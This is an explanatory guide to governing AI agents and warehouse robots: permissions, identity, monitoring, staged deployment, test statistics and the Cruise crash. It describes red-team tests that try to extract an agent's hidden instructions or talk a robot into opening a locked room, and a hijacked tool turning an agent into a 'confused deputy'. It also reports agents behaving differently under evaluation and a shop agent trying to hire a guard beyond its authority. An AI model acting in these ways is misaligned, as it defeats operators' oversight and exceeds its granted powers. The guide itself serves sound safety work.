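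- how technical controls enforce those limits
- test results, and the evidence needed to widen its authority
- monitoring, incidents and a log of changes
- approvals and the date of the next review

Each profile covers one deployment. If the warehouse also used the same robot in its public showroom, that deployment would need its own profile because the hazards would be different.

A selection test should use the real building, or a close copy, and include requests that the agent ought to refuse. The warehouse could mark 20 uprights with harmless fake damage and count how many the robot finds. One good result isn't enough, because 20 defects are too few to measure the robot's detection rate precisely. IMDA advises repeating tests, varying the conditions and examining the whole workflow as well as the final output. The workflow matters because a robot could produce a correct report but drive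 through a closed aisle to do it.

Testers should also try to persuade the agent to break its limits. In one of IMDA's case studies, the consultancy Knovel tested an office agent at City Developments, a Singapore property company. Testers logged in as users with restricted access and asked increasingly indirect questions about data they weren't allowed to see. They also gave the agent partly correct versions of its hidden instructions to see whether it would fill in the rest. At the warehouse, a stranger in a high-visibility jacket could ask the robot to open the battery room, first without giving a reason, then claiming to smell burning, and then claiming that the manager had already agreed.

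Passing such a test doesn't guarantee the same behaviour at work. The Australian Cyber Security Centre warns that agents based on language models may act differently during an evaluation, as a job applicant may. Continued, unannounced testing after the start date is the usual remedy, and it also works for agents.

A background check on a person covers references and perhaps a criminal record. For an agent, the warehouse needs a list of the components and their suppliers, a history of recalls and incidents, and details of where the robot's images go. It should also ask other customers about their experience and which version they used, because a good reference for last year's model may not apply to the current one.

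### Signing the contract and issuing the keys

An AI agent can't sign a contract, so the warehouse signs with the companies that supply the robot and its software. IMDA recommends terms on security, performance and data protection. If a supplier won't provide enough visibility and control, it advises organisations to narrow the agent's job or use another supplier. For a physical agent, the contract should also require suppliers to give notice of updates and allow the warehouse to delay them.

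Tomašev and colleagues go further and propose smart contracts, programs that carry out agreed terms automatically. Each contract would pair a performance requirement with a way to verify it and a penalty for failure. It would also protect whoever does the work, for example with compensation if the delegator cancels. This could work for a requirement such as "complete the patrol by 5 a.m.", which a program can check against a clock, but it would work badly for "report all visible damage", because someone has to judge whether a dent was visible, and the warehouse and the supplier may disagree.

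The agent then needs its own identity, much as an employee needs a staff badge. If two robots share a password, nobody can tell from the records which one opened the battery room. According to IMDA, each agent should have a unique identity that is tied to a person, a department or a supervising agent and that other systems can verify cryptographically. The Australian Cyber Security Centre advises keeping a trusted registry of agents and refusing access to any that isn't on it.

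At the battery room door, such a system might work like this:

1. The robot sends a request signed with a secret key that only it holds.
2. The door controller checks the signature against the public key in the registry.
3. It checks that the robot's role includes this door at this hour.
4. It unlocks the door for 60 seconds and records the robot, the time and the reason for the visit.
5. The permission expires, and the robot must ask again next time.

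Short-lived permissions limit the damage if somebody steals the agent's key or tricks the agent. In one scenario from the Australian Cyber Security Centre, a company gives a purchasing agent broad access to its finances, email and contracts. An attacker who takes over a minor tool the agent uses gains all of the agent's powers. The attacker's payments look legitimate in the records because a trusted agent made them. Security engineers call an agent misused this way a confused deputy. In a warehouse, the confused deputy could be a robot that opens a locked cage for a visitor who has no key.

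IMDA's rule of thumb is that people shouldn't give an agent more authority than they have themselves. For example, a supervisor who can spend £200 can't authorise the robot to spend £500. This is harder to apply when the agent works for several people. A request from an engineer might justify opening an electrical cabinet, but the same request from a cleaner would not. IMDA acknowledges that current identity systems struggle with agents that act for people with different permissions.

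A physical agent's key identifies the machine, but its model determines much of its behaviour. The registry should therefore record both the robot's serial number and the approved software version. The Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends that agents prove cryptographically that they are running the expected, unmodified code. With this check, the door could stay shut to a robot whose software had changed since it was approved.

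### Induction, management and dismissal

A new inspector learns at induction where the exits are and whom to call. An agent can be given a map and a list of rules, but most of its induction should be for the people who work around it. The night shift needs to know what the robot may do, how to stop it and who is in charge of it. A checklist would be a sensible record, signed after each worker has pressed the stop button once and watched what happens.

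The agent also needs a named manager who can be reached by phone. The World Economic Forum divides the job between an operations owner, who supervises the agent and responds to incidents, and a risk owner, who approves its authority. It advises companies to decide in advance what happens when the two disagree. A small business may have to give both roles to one person, but then the person who wants the patrol finished also decides whether the robot is safe enough to do it. A part-time safety adviser could act as the risk owner instead.

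An appraisal should compare the agent's record with its role document, covering defects found and missed, false alarms, money spent, near misses and the time staff spent helping it. It should cover the supervisor too. IMDA suggests tracking how often people reject or change an agent's actions and how quickly they respond, since a very low rejection rate or very fast approvals may mean that nobody is reading the requests. The results can inform decisions about probation and any later increase in authority. An agent doesn't learn from an appraisal the way an employee might, so somebody has to change its instructions, tools, permissions or model and then test it again.

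According to the World Economic Forum, an organisation suspending an agent must be able to pause it, revoke its access and return its work to people without delay. With a robot, the order matters. If the manager cancels its keys while it is in the battery room, it may be unable to open the door and leave, so she should normally send it to its parking bay before cancelling them. If someone may have hijacked the robot, staff should press the emergency stop, cancel the keys at once and push it out of the way afterwards.

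To dismiss the agent, the warehouse has to switch off the robot, remove the agent from the registry, cancel its open orders, recover its site maps and images from the supplier, and preserve the logs. It should also check that somebody is now inspecting the racks. Forgotten agents are a risk, which is one reason IMDA wants a central system to issue and track every agent's identity.

### A role document for a night inspection robot

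The figures and names below are invented. A real warehouse would base its limits on a risk assessment.

| Heading | Entry |
|---|---|
| Role | Night inspection robot, unit 2, Warehouse B |
| Purpose | Find damaged racking, leaks, blocked fire exits and overheating chargers before the morning shift. The robot adds to the engineer's inspections and doesn't replace them |
| Approved version | Robot serial number 0417, software release 4.2, site map of 1 February 2027 |
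| Site and hours | Aisles 1 to 24 and the battery room, 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. No access to the loading dock, offices or changing rooms |
| Physical limits | 0.8 m/s at most; the certified scanner stops the robot when anyone is too close |
| May do alone | Plan its route, take photographs and temperatures, file repair requests, order listed parts |
| Must ask first | Enter a closed aisle, use a new supplier, repeat an inspection that would delay the morning shift |
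| Must never | Declare a rack safe to load, move goods, change its own permissions, override the scanner, ask anyone to climb or to touch damaged racking |
| Spending limit | £100 an order and £250 a week, enforced by the payment system |
| Urgent findings | Sound the local alarm and call the night supervisor on extension 201. After two minutes without an answer, call the duty manager on 202. The building's fire system works separately |
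| Logs | Route, commands, findings, orders, approvals and software version. Keep for 12 months, or longer after an injury, where the agent can't alter them |
| Manager | Helen Marsh, night operations. Deputy: Paul Denny. Risk owner: the site safety manager |
| Next review | 1 August 2027, and after any incident, software update or change of layout |
| Grounds for suspension | Contact with a person, entry to a forbidden area, more than one miss in 10 planted defects, unexplained spending, an unapproved update, missing logs |
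| During suspension | Anyone on site may stop the robot. The night supervisor walks the aisles with a paper checklist until the risk owner approves its return |

A line in a role document has no effect until something enforces it. The payment system can enforce the spending limit, the scanner can stop the robot, and the battery room door can stay locked. But no sensor detects whether the agent has asked someone to climb a rack, so the night shift must know to refuse. The manager should go through the document and write down what would happen if the agent ignored each line. If the manager has no answer for a line, the agent needs a new control or a narrower job.

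The entry under "purpose" is probably the most important. If the engineer keeps inspecting the racks as carefully as before, the warehouse is as safe as it was without the robot, even when the robot misses a defect. If the robot replaces the engineer, a missed defect could lead to a collapse.

### How three sets of guidance compare

Singapore launched the first version of its framework on 22 January 2026, according to MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). IMDA published version 1.5 on 20 May, after feedback from more than 60 companies, and updated it on 5 June. The "Five Eyes" guidance comes from cybersecurity agencies in Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US. CISA (2026) announced it on 1 May. The World Economic Forum published its playbook in May.

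| | IMDA | Australian Cyber Security Centre and partners | World Economic Forum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accountability | Stays with the deployer and its people; divide duties among leaders, product teams, security teams and users | Set out legal accountability and ownership of risks in company policy | Name the people who own the deployment, its operation and its risks |
| Permissions | The minimum needed, limited in time, and no more than the authorising person has | The minimum needed, with credentials that expire; low-risk, non-sensitive tasks only | Mark actions as permitted, conditional or prohibited; consider spending caps |
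| Identity | Unique, verifiable and centrally managed; record on whose behalf the agent acts | Unique keys or certificates; block agents that aren't in the registry | Record it in the agent's profile and use the company's access system |
| Human approval | For high-stakes, irreversible or unusual actions; check that approval still works | Before high-impact actions; people decide which actions these are | At checkpoints for consequential events, though fixed rules can replace people at scale |

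The three largely agree on giving agents minimal access and making particular people responsible for them. They differ more on which jobs are suitable. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners would restrict agents to low-risk tasks for now. The robot's night patrol might qualify while the engineer keeps inspecting the racks, but probably not if the robot took over those inspections. IMDA asks organisations to weigh the risks of each use and decide whether they can accept what remains, which gives them more room for judgement but also makes it easier to underestimate the risks.

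The World Economic Forum is open to automatic checkpoints, which is sensible for rules that a machine can apply exactly. A payment system can block every order above £100 without the lapses of a tired reviewer. But a fixed rule won't catch an order for a routine part when the engineer has condemned the rack it is for. A person should still review cases like this, as long as there are few enough to read properly.

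All three are voluntary and mainly address software agents, so they help much more with digital security, such as passwords, than with physical safety, such as braking distances. A deployer should use these controls in addition to a machine's safety functions, never in place of them.

### Where the employee analogy fails

The threat of dismissal gives employees a reason to be careful, because they would lose wages and have to explain themselves to their next employer. Neither applies to an agent. Writing "you will be switched off if you miss a defect" in its instructions might change its output, but it would be strange to rely on that. The agent also can't compensate anyone it injures. The warehouse therefore has to direct incentives at people and companies that can respond to them, for example by making part of the supplier's fee depend on how many planted defects the agent finds.

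Copies also share faults, so a second robot with the same model is a poor check on the first. The World Economic Forum warns that a single weakness in a shared model can affect all of an organisation's agents at once. After a serious failure, the manager should consider suspending every robot running the same version of the model, including those that have had no failures. If she suspects only a fault specific to one robot, such as a loose camera, she can suspend just that robot.

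One advantage of sharing is that a supplier can correct a fault in every copy of an agent, whereas an employer has to retrain people one at a time. But an update can also introduce a new fault at every site overnight. An employee's habits usually change slowly enough for colleagues to notice, while an update can replace a cautious agent with a hasty one that has the same name, badge and role document.

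For this reason, IMDA lists model updates among the material changes that may need a full review. If the supplier released one update a month and the warehouse tested each for three nights, the robot would spend about 10% of its nights on tests. With two robots, the warehouse could test the update on one while the other patrolled with the old version. Refusing updates would avoid this testing but might leave a known security hole open.

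The hiring analogy also encourages people to expect common sense from an agent. A manager who tells a new inspector to "keep an eye on aisle 9" can assume that the inspector will mention a gas smell unprompted, but a robot without a gas sensor can't detect the gas. Calling the agent a colleague may make this difference easier to forget, and may also tempt managers to blame "the new hire" for their own decisions.

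Thinking of deployment as hiring reminds an organisation to define the agent's job, control its access and appoint a manager, but it is a poor guide to how the agent will behave.

### A machine, a contractor or a licensed operator?

An organisation could use other familiar arrangements as its model instead.

| Model | What it gets right | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Buying a machine | Guards, stopping distances, maintenance and the maker's instructions | The agent chooses its actions, and an update can change how it chooses |
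| Engaging a contractor | A company promises a result, carries insurance and can pay for its failures | The warehouse still controls the floor, the visitors and much of the risk |
| Licensing an operator | Permission depends on a test, covers stated conditions and can expire | A driver is still the same person the day after the test |
| Hiring an employee | Daily supervision, limited authority and regular appraisal | The agent isn't deterred, accountable or unique |

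For a robot that can injure someone, the machine model should come first, because good management can't make up for a scanner whose field is too short. The operator's licence is the best model for deciding where the robot may work, because a licence covers particular conditions, much as a forklift certificate covers particular trucks. The warehouse would have to issue the licence for one combination of robot, software and site, and withdraw it when any of the three changed.

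The contractor model fits when the supplier runs the service, which means monitoring the robot, repairing it and guaranteeing the inspections. It then makes sense to pay for results and let the supplier choose the methods. If the supplier only delivers the robot, calling the supplier a contractor hides the fact that nobody is running the robot. Even a contractor that runs the service needs the warehouse to report wet floors and keep visitors out of the aisles.

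The employee model is most useful for an agent without a body, such as one that manages a shop, because nearly all of the agent's limits are limits on its authority.

### When the agent delegates

The inspection agent may pass work to other agents, such as asking a repair agent to fix a light in aisle 12. In the World Economic Forum's scheme, the repair agent may then do only what both agents have permission to do. If the inspection agent can spend £250 a week and the repair agent £1,000, the repair agent is limited to £250 on this job. Otherwise, an agent could get around its limits by asking one with broader permissions for help.

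Applied strictly, this rule blocks some reasonable requests. The light is 6 metres up, and the inspection agent has no permission to operate a lift, so the repair agent couldn't use one either. A human manager without a forklift licence can still ask a licensed driver to move a pallet. The warehouse could make "request a repair at height" a separate permission. The inspection agent could then make the request, and the repair agent would still need its usual approval before raising the lift.

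The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners add that agents shouldn't start unapproved delegations without an expiry time and a record of who granted what to whom. The record matters because an instruction can change as agents pass it on. Suppose a planner tells a second agent to clear aisle 9 for inspection. The second agent tells a forklift to move the pallets out of aisle 9, and the forklift leaves them in the nearest free space, in front of a fire exit. Each instruction looked reasonable to the agent that received it. Tomašev and colleagues see this danger in a wide zone of indifference, because each agent passes the request on without considering its purpose.

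Small losses of meaning accumulate as an instruction passes from one agent to the next. If each of three agents preserves the meaning 95% of the time, and their errors are independent, the whole chain does so about 86% of the time. Testing each agent separately wouldn't reveal the blocked exit, so the warehouse has to test the whole chain. It should also paint a forbidden zone around the exit and enter it on every robot's map, which would prevent the accident however the agents worded their requests.

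Delegation to people needs different limits, because people get tired and hurt. Tomašev and colleagues note that software already assigns tasks and sets performance targets in ride-hailing and logistics, and they cite research linking such systems to stress, health risks and worse jobs. The inspection agent could have a similar effect without anyone intending it. If it assigns the night worker 40 possible leaks to check, at three minutes each, the checks will take two hours of his shift. If his manager still expects the usual amount of work, he may start running to keep up.

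The warehouse should cap such requests, perhaps at five a night, and count the time as part of the worker's job. In each message, the agent should identify itself as an AI agent and explain why it needs a person. The worker must be able to refuse without penalty and reach a human manager who can settle disagreements. Tomašev and colleagues argue that contracts should protect those who receive work as rigorously as those who assign it.

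The agent should also have no power to hire people, discipline them or change their duties. Anthropic's shop agent once tried to recruit a customer as a security guard, although it had no authority to employ people. In the warehouse, the agent may ask the night worker to look at a puddle from a safe distance. If someone has to isolate the electricity first, the request should go to Helen Marsh, who can check whether the worker is qualified and whether he is working alone.

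## When should an agent's authority be widened or withdrawn?

A new agent should start with few permissions in its role document, because nobody yet knows how it will behave at that site. Before the agent starts work, the deployer should write down what evidence would justify giving it more authority and what would justify taking some away. If this is left until later, a manager whose robot already saves money every night has a reason to find the evidence good enough.

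### From simulation to working alone

Suppose a warehouse wants a forklift agent to move pallets at night with nobody watching. In a staged deployment, the agent reaches that level of autonomy in five steps, and the first two put nobody at risk.

| Stage | What the agent does | Evidence for moving on | Go back a stage if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Moves virtual pallets in a copy of the warehouse | It passes every listed hazard test, and the virtual forklift brakes like the real one | (First stage) |
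| Observing | Receives live sensor data and records what it would do while a person drives | Reviewers find no dangerous choices and can explain each disagreement with the driver | Reviewers find a hazard that the simulation lacked |
| Acting with approval | Proposes each move and waits | Reviewers rarely need to reject a move, and they catch bad ones planted as tests | It proposes something dangerous |
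| Acting under supervision | Moves pallets while a person watches | It completes an agreed number of moves without a failure, and supervisors stop it in time during drills | A supervisor has to prevent an injury |
| Acting alone within limits | Works in approved aisles at approved hours | Audits and drills continue | It meets any condition for suspension |

In simulation, testers can put a kneeling electrician in bay 4 a thousand times without hurting anyone, but the agent meets only the hazards that somebody programmed. Observing a human driver, often called shadow mode, exposes the agent to real dust, reflections and badly stacked pallets, but not to the results of its own choices. If the agent would have turned left where the driver turned right, the recording doesn't show what was on the left.

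Most of the testers in Anthropic's experiment approved a dangerous command, so a high approval rate is weak evidence at the third stage, and the warehouse needs planted proposals.

Supervision makes it hard to tell what counts as a failure, because when a supervisor presses the stop button, nobody knows whether the forklift would have stopped by itself. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report from the research organisation RAND, describes how car developers analyse such interventions to work out what the car would have done. A warehouse can do the same with its logs, but it should count doubtful cases as failures.

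The warehouse should also widen one permission at a time. If it raises the forklift's speed limit and opens a new aisle to it in the same week, and near misses double, managers can't tell which change was responsible. Different permissions can be at different stages, so the forklift might work alone in the aisles but still need approval to enter the loading dock.

Grab, the Singapore company that starts in simulation and then uses a few robots, also consulted the community before the public could ride in its driverless vehicles. Wood reports that the pilot covered 40,000 kilometres and that the testing and consultation before public rides took months. Consultation is easy to skip in a warehouse, but night-shift workers may know, for example, that drivers cut through bay 4 at 2 a.m.

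### How many clean tasks are enough?

If the forklift fails in a fraction p of its moves, and the moves are independent, its chance of completing n moves without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives approximately:

p = 3 / n

By the statistical rule of three, a warehouse whose forklift has made 300 moves without a failure can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1 in 100. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, the warehouse needs about 30,000 moves without a failure, which takes 150 nights at 200 moves a night.

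One failure raises the required number of moves to about 47,000, and two raise it to about 63,000. The warehouse should set the number of moves in advance, because a team that tests until the figures look good may stop during a lucky run. If the warehouse fixes the fault, it can't discard the failure and still count the earlier clean moves, because the forklift now runs different software.

Whether a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 is good enough depends on the kind of failure. At 200 moves a night, it allows one failure every 50 nights. That is tolerable if the forklift leaves a pallet in the wrong bay, but not if it hits someone. No warehouse could run enough trials to rule out rare injuries, so the certified scanner and the brakes have to protect against them.

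The weakest assumption is that the moves are independent. Moving identical pallets between the same two bays 30,000 times is little evidence of how the agent would handle a broken pallet in a dark aisle. If the floor is wet for 1% of the moves, only 300 are wet moves, and 300 clean moves rule out only a wet-floor failure rate above 1 in 100. The warehouse should therefore count clean moves separately for each condition that could affect the failure rate.

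Even if the vehicles in Grab's pilot never crashed, 40,000 kilometres of driving would only rule out a rate above about one crash in 13,000 kilometres. Human drivers have a reported crash about once in 850,000 kilometres, according to the American figures that Kalra and Paddock use.

### Re-testing after an update

The rule of three applies only if the machine hasn't changed since the test. Automation World's *The Future Of Physical AI Will Be Built On Trust*, an opinion article, argues that an assessment covers a particular product under specified conditions, and that a later software version may behave differently. It doesn't recommend treating each update as an entirely new product. A warehouse that needs 150 nights of tests couldn't finish them before the next update if updates arrived every month.

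How much testing to repeat depends on what the update could affect. New wording on the forklift's screen needs a quick check. A new map needs a supervised drive through the changed aisles. A new planning model should go back to observing. Any change to speed, braking or the scanner's field requires recalculating the stopping distances.

Recordings of past moves can shorten the work of checking new software. Suppose the warehouse feeds the sensor data from 30,000 old forklift moves into the new version, and it makes the same decision as the old version in 29,400 of them. Engineers can then concentrate on the 600 that differ. But the recordings cover only past conditions, and one early difference could take the forklift somewhere the old version never went.

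The warehouse might follow this with 1,000 supervised moves. If none fails, that alone shows only that the failure rate is below about 3 in 1,000. Any stronger claim depends on the new version being similar to the old one, and the warehouse should record that assumption so that others can challenge it.

The benchmark from Qin and colleagues suggests two useful measures for this period: whether skill sequences still work after an upgrade and how often operators have to return to the old version. If the update also closed a security hole, the warehouse may have to keep the new version and narrow the forklift's permissions until the tests are complete.

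### What hundreds of millions of miles can show

Kalra and Paddock applied the same statistics to driverless cars. In 2013, crashes on American roads killed 1.09 people for every 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars had a death rate no higher than this, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

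This is the minimum, because it assumes no deaths at all. Suppose instead that the company wants to estimate a death rate of this size to within 20%. It would need to observe about 96 deaths, and the distance would be:

n = (1.96 / 0.2)² / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) = about 8.8 billion miles

The same 100 cars would need 400 years. Safer cars would take even longer to test, because there would be fewer deaths to count. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries before release.

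Google's fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles by itself when RAND wrote its report. Its successor, Waymo, reports 271.3 million miles with no human driver by June 2026. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) says Waymo had reported 170.7 million by the end of 2025. At that rate, a fleet can cover RAND's minimum distance in about a year and a half. But Waymo collected most of its miles after it started carrying the public, and they span many software versions. The company says it still can't draw a statistical conclusion about deaths.

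It can draw a conclusion about injuries, which are more common. The newest peer-reviewed comparison, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), covers 56.7 million driverless miles up to January 2025 and uses police records of human crashes on similar roads in the same places as its benchmark. Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections (confidence interval 87% to 99%). None of the 11 crash types was significantly more common for Waymo's cars than for human drivers.

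Waymo applies the same methods to the newer mileage on its website and reports 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers (0.67 per million miles against 3.77). The human figure is adjusted upward because people don't report about 32% of injury crashes to the police. Without the adjustment, the reduction would still be about 74%.

These are Waymo's own studies, though it publishes the data for others to check. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), found a similar but smaller effect. They read the crash reports and counted only the incidents they judged a reasonable person would have reported to the police. On that count, Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer crashes than human drivers from 2021 to 2024. The rate was 76% lower in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, according to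 IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). The Austin figure is weak evidence because the whole comparison includes only 64 Waymo crashes.

Another objection is that the human average includes drunk drivers and old cars. Insurance data partly address the point about old cars. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing* reports that over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of the latest generation of cars. There is no equally good comparison with sober, attentive drivers, because nobody records how many miles they drive.

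The evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people on city streets is therefore strong. It doesn't transfer to other companies, which don't have to publish their mileage, as IIHS points out. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) works without mileage by comparing the mix of crash types across all companies, but that can't show how often their cars crash. The evidence also doesn't transfer to other roads. Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways, where California banned its cars in November 2026.

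*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) ranks comparisons that account for distance driven above raw incident counts. A warehouse buying a robot should likewise compare collisions relative to operating hours. Four collisions would be alarming in 10,000 hours but might be excellent in 10 million, so a buyer can learn very little from a supplier that discloses collisions without operating hours.

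### Arguing that a machine is safe enough

Since no single test can settle the question, developers also write a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, with evidence for each claim. Waymo says it relies on its safety case rather than its crash statistics to decide whether a new version is ready.

For the forklift, the main claim might be that it won't injure anyone in aisles 1 to 24. That depends on narrower claims: the scanner detects anyone in the forklift's path, the brakes stop the forklift within the scanner's field, and nobody can reach it from a side the scanner doesn't cover. The evidence might be a certificate for the scanner, weekly brake tests and a survey of the aisles. Writing out the argument also reveals its assumptions, such as that the floor is dry.

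UL 4600, first published by the American safety organisation UL in 2020, sets out what a safety case for an autonomous vehicle should address. It requires independent assessment, and it requires the developer to track indicators after release to check whether the safety case's claims still hold, but it doesn't prescribe a number of test miles or a pass mark. If a warehouse claims that its autonomous forklift stops within 0.8 metres and a brake test measures 1 metre, its safety case has failed, even if nobody has been hurt.

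Critics object that a developer can start a safety case from the conclusion it needs, collect evidence in favour, and stop when the document looks complete. In 2006, a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people aboard. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found in 2009 that the people preparing the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, largely because they assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of successful flying was safe anyway.

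Defenders reply that independent assessors can correct this bias by looking for flaws in the argument. That helps, but the Nimrod case had an independent adviser too, and the review found that the adviser had not done its job properly. Besides formal independence, assessors need the raw test data as well as the finished document, a fee that doesn't depend on their answer, and the power to delay the launch. The warehouse could also ask them to start from the opposite claim, that the forklift will injure someone this year, and work out how that would most likely happen.

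### The Cruise crash

On 2 October 2023, a driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and fled. The impact threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a company owned mostly by General Motors (GM), and the taxi hit her as well. Cruise describes this second collision as unavoidable.

The taxi hit her with its front and stopped, but its software treated the collision as a side impact. The taxi then tried to reach its minimal risk condition by pulling over, and dragged her about 20 feet. She was seriously injured. According to a passage quoted by IoT World Today, a human driver would have known that the car had hit something and would have investigated before driving on.

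Cruise's first explanations to the public and regulators focused on the other driver and left out the dragging. When its staff met regulators the next day, they tried to play the full video, but a poor internet connection kept freezing it. They didn't tell the regulators what the missing part showed, according to OPB's *GM's driverless car company Cruise is under investigation by several agencies* (2024). California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, and Self Drive News attributes the decision to the incomplete disclosure.

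Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate. The firm interviewed 88 employees and contractors and reviewed more than 200,000 documents (Rogerson, 2024, *Accident report slams Cruise leadership*). It blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators (Fortune, 2024), and found "a fundamental misapprehension" of the company's obligations to the public (Michigan Public, 2024). But it didn't conclude that Cruise had meant to mislead anyone.

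The report is detailed and often unflattering, which makes it more believable, but its gaps are less reassuring. Smith (2024), in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, points out that the law firm represented GM as well as Cruise, and that the report does not cover GM's internal discussions.

In 2024, Cruise agreed to pay penalties of $112,500 to California's utilities regulator and $1.5 million to the federal regulator NHTSA. In November, it admitted giving NHTSA a false report that omitted the dragging, and agreed to a $500,000 criminal fine. GM gave up on robotaxis the next month and turned to automation for privately owned cars, as TechCrunch reported in an article listed in *Navigating the Edge with the State-of-the-Art Insights into Corner Case Identification* (2025). The penalties totaled about $2.1 million, so losing its permits and the regulators' trust probably hurt Cruise much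 more.

To avoid the reporting failure, a deployer's written incident report should cover everything the machine did until rescuers reached the injured person, including any movement after the first contact. The first sentence should state the worst known fact. Investigators should receive the full recording as a file, because a video played during a meeting can freeze. Somebody other than the operations manager should send it.

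The crash also shows why a deployer shouldn't wait to establish fault before suspending a machine. Another driver caused the first collision, but any Cruise car with the same software might have dragged a person the same way. The state took 22 days to suspend the permits, whereas a warehouse can park its forklifts within minutes and investigate afterwards.

### Triggers for withdrawal

Conditions for suspension should be specific enough that a night supervisor can apply them without a meeting. The numbers below are illustrative.

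| Trigger | Suspend when | What to suspend | Before it works again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury | Anyone needs hospital treatment, whoever seems to be at fault | Every machine with the same software, until investigators rule out a shared cause | An independent person accepts the explanation and the tests of the remedy |
| Repeated boundary exits | One exit endangers someone, or four minor exits occur in a month | The machine, or its access to that area | Engineers find the cause, and the machine repeats the supervised stage |
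| Missing logs | Records are missing for any incident, or for more than 1% of moves | The machine | Logging works, and unrecorded moves no longer count as clean |
| Untested update | The software differs from the approved version | Every machine that received it | The site tests the update or restores the old version |
| Too few supervisors | Staffing falls below the plan, or people respond too slowly in a drill | Enough machines to restore the planned ratio | Staff return, or pass a new drill |

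The threshold of four minor exits a month is a compromise between catching faults and avoiding needless suspensions. Suppose the warehouse has accepted an average of one minor exit a month, such as a wheel crossing a painted line. A forklift that hasn't changed will still have four or more in about 2% of months by chance, so the trigger will suspend it needlessly about once every four years. If a fault raises the average to four a month, the trigger has a 57% chance of catching it in the first month. A threshold of three would raise that chance to 76% but cause a needless suspension about once a year.

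Missing logs should be a separate trigger, because a record that shows no failures may only mean that nobody recorded them. Qin and colleagues say a complete record covers who requested an action, who or what carried it out, and which checks applied.

A site that is short of supervisors can park some of its forklifts rather than all of them. If the plan requires one supervisor for every four forklifts and one of three supervisors goes home ill, four of the 12 forklifts should park. Software can enforce this by releasing only as many forklifts as the supervisors on duty can cover, so that a manager under pressure doesn't have to make the decision.

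The main argument against quick suspension is that it can also hurt people. By Waymo's figures, human drivers have about 3.1 more injury crashes per million miles than its cars do. If Waymo stopped for a month and people drove the roughly 17 million miles instead, there would be about 50 more injury crashes at that rate. Waymo also cites a RAND study that found that releasing cars only slightly safer than human drivers could prevent more harm than waiting years for much safer ones.

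This is a good reason to keep suspensions narrow when the evidence allows it. California's freeway ban, for example, left Waymo's cars on city streets, where their record is best. It is a poor reason to keep running a machine with an unexplained fault that other machines may share, because the earlier statistics may no longer describe how the machine performs. It is also weaker in a warehouse, where pallets that a robot forklift would move at night may be able to wait until morning.

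A suspended agent shouldn't go straight back to working alone. If the forklift entered a closed aisle because of a mapping error, engineers can correct the map, test it in simulation and then supervise the forklift in the affected aisles. If they can't explain why the forklift went in, it should go back to observing while a person drives.
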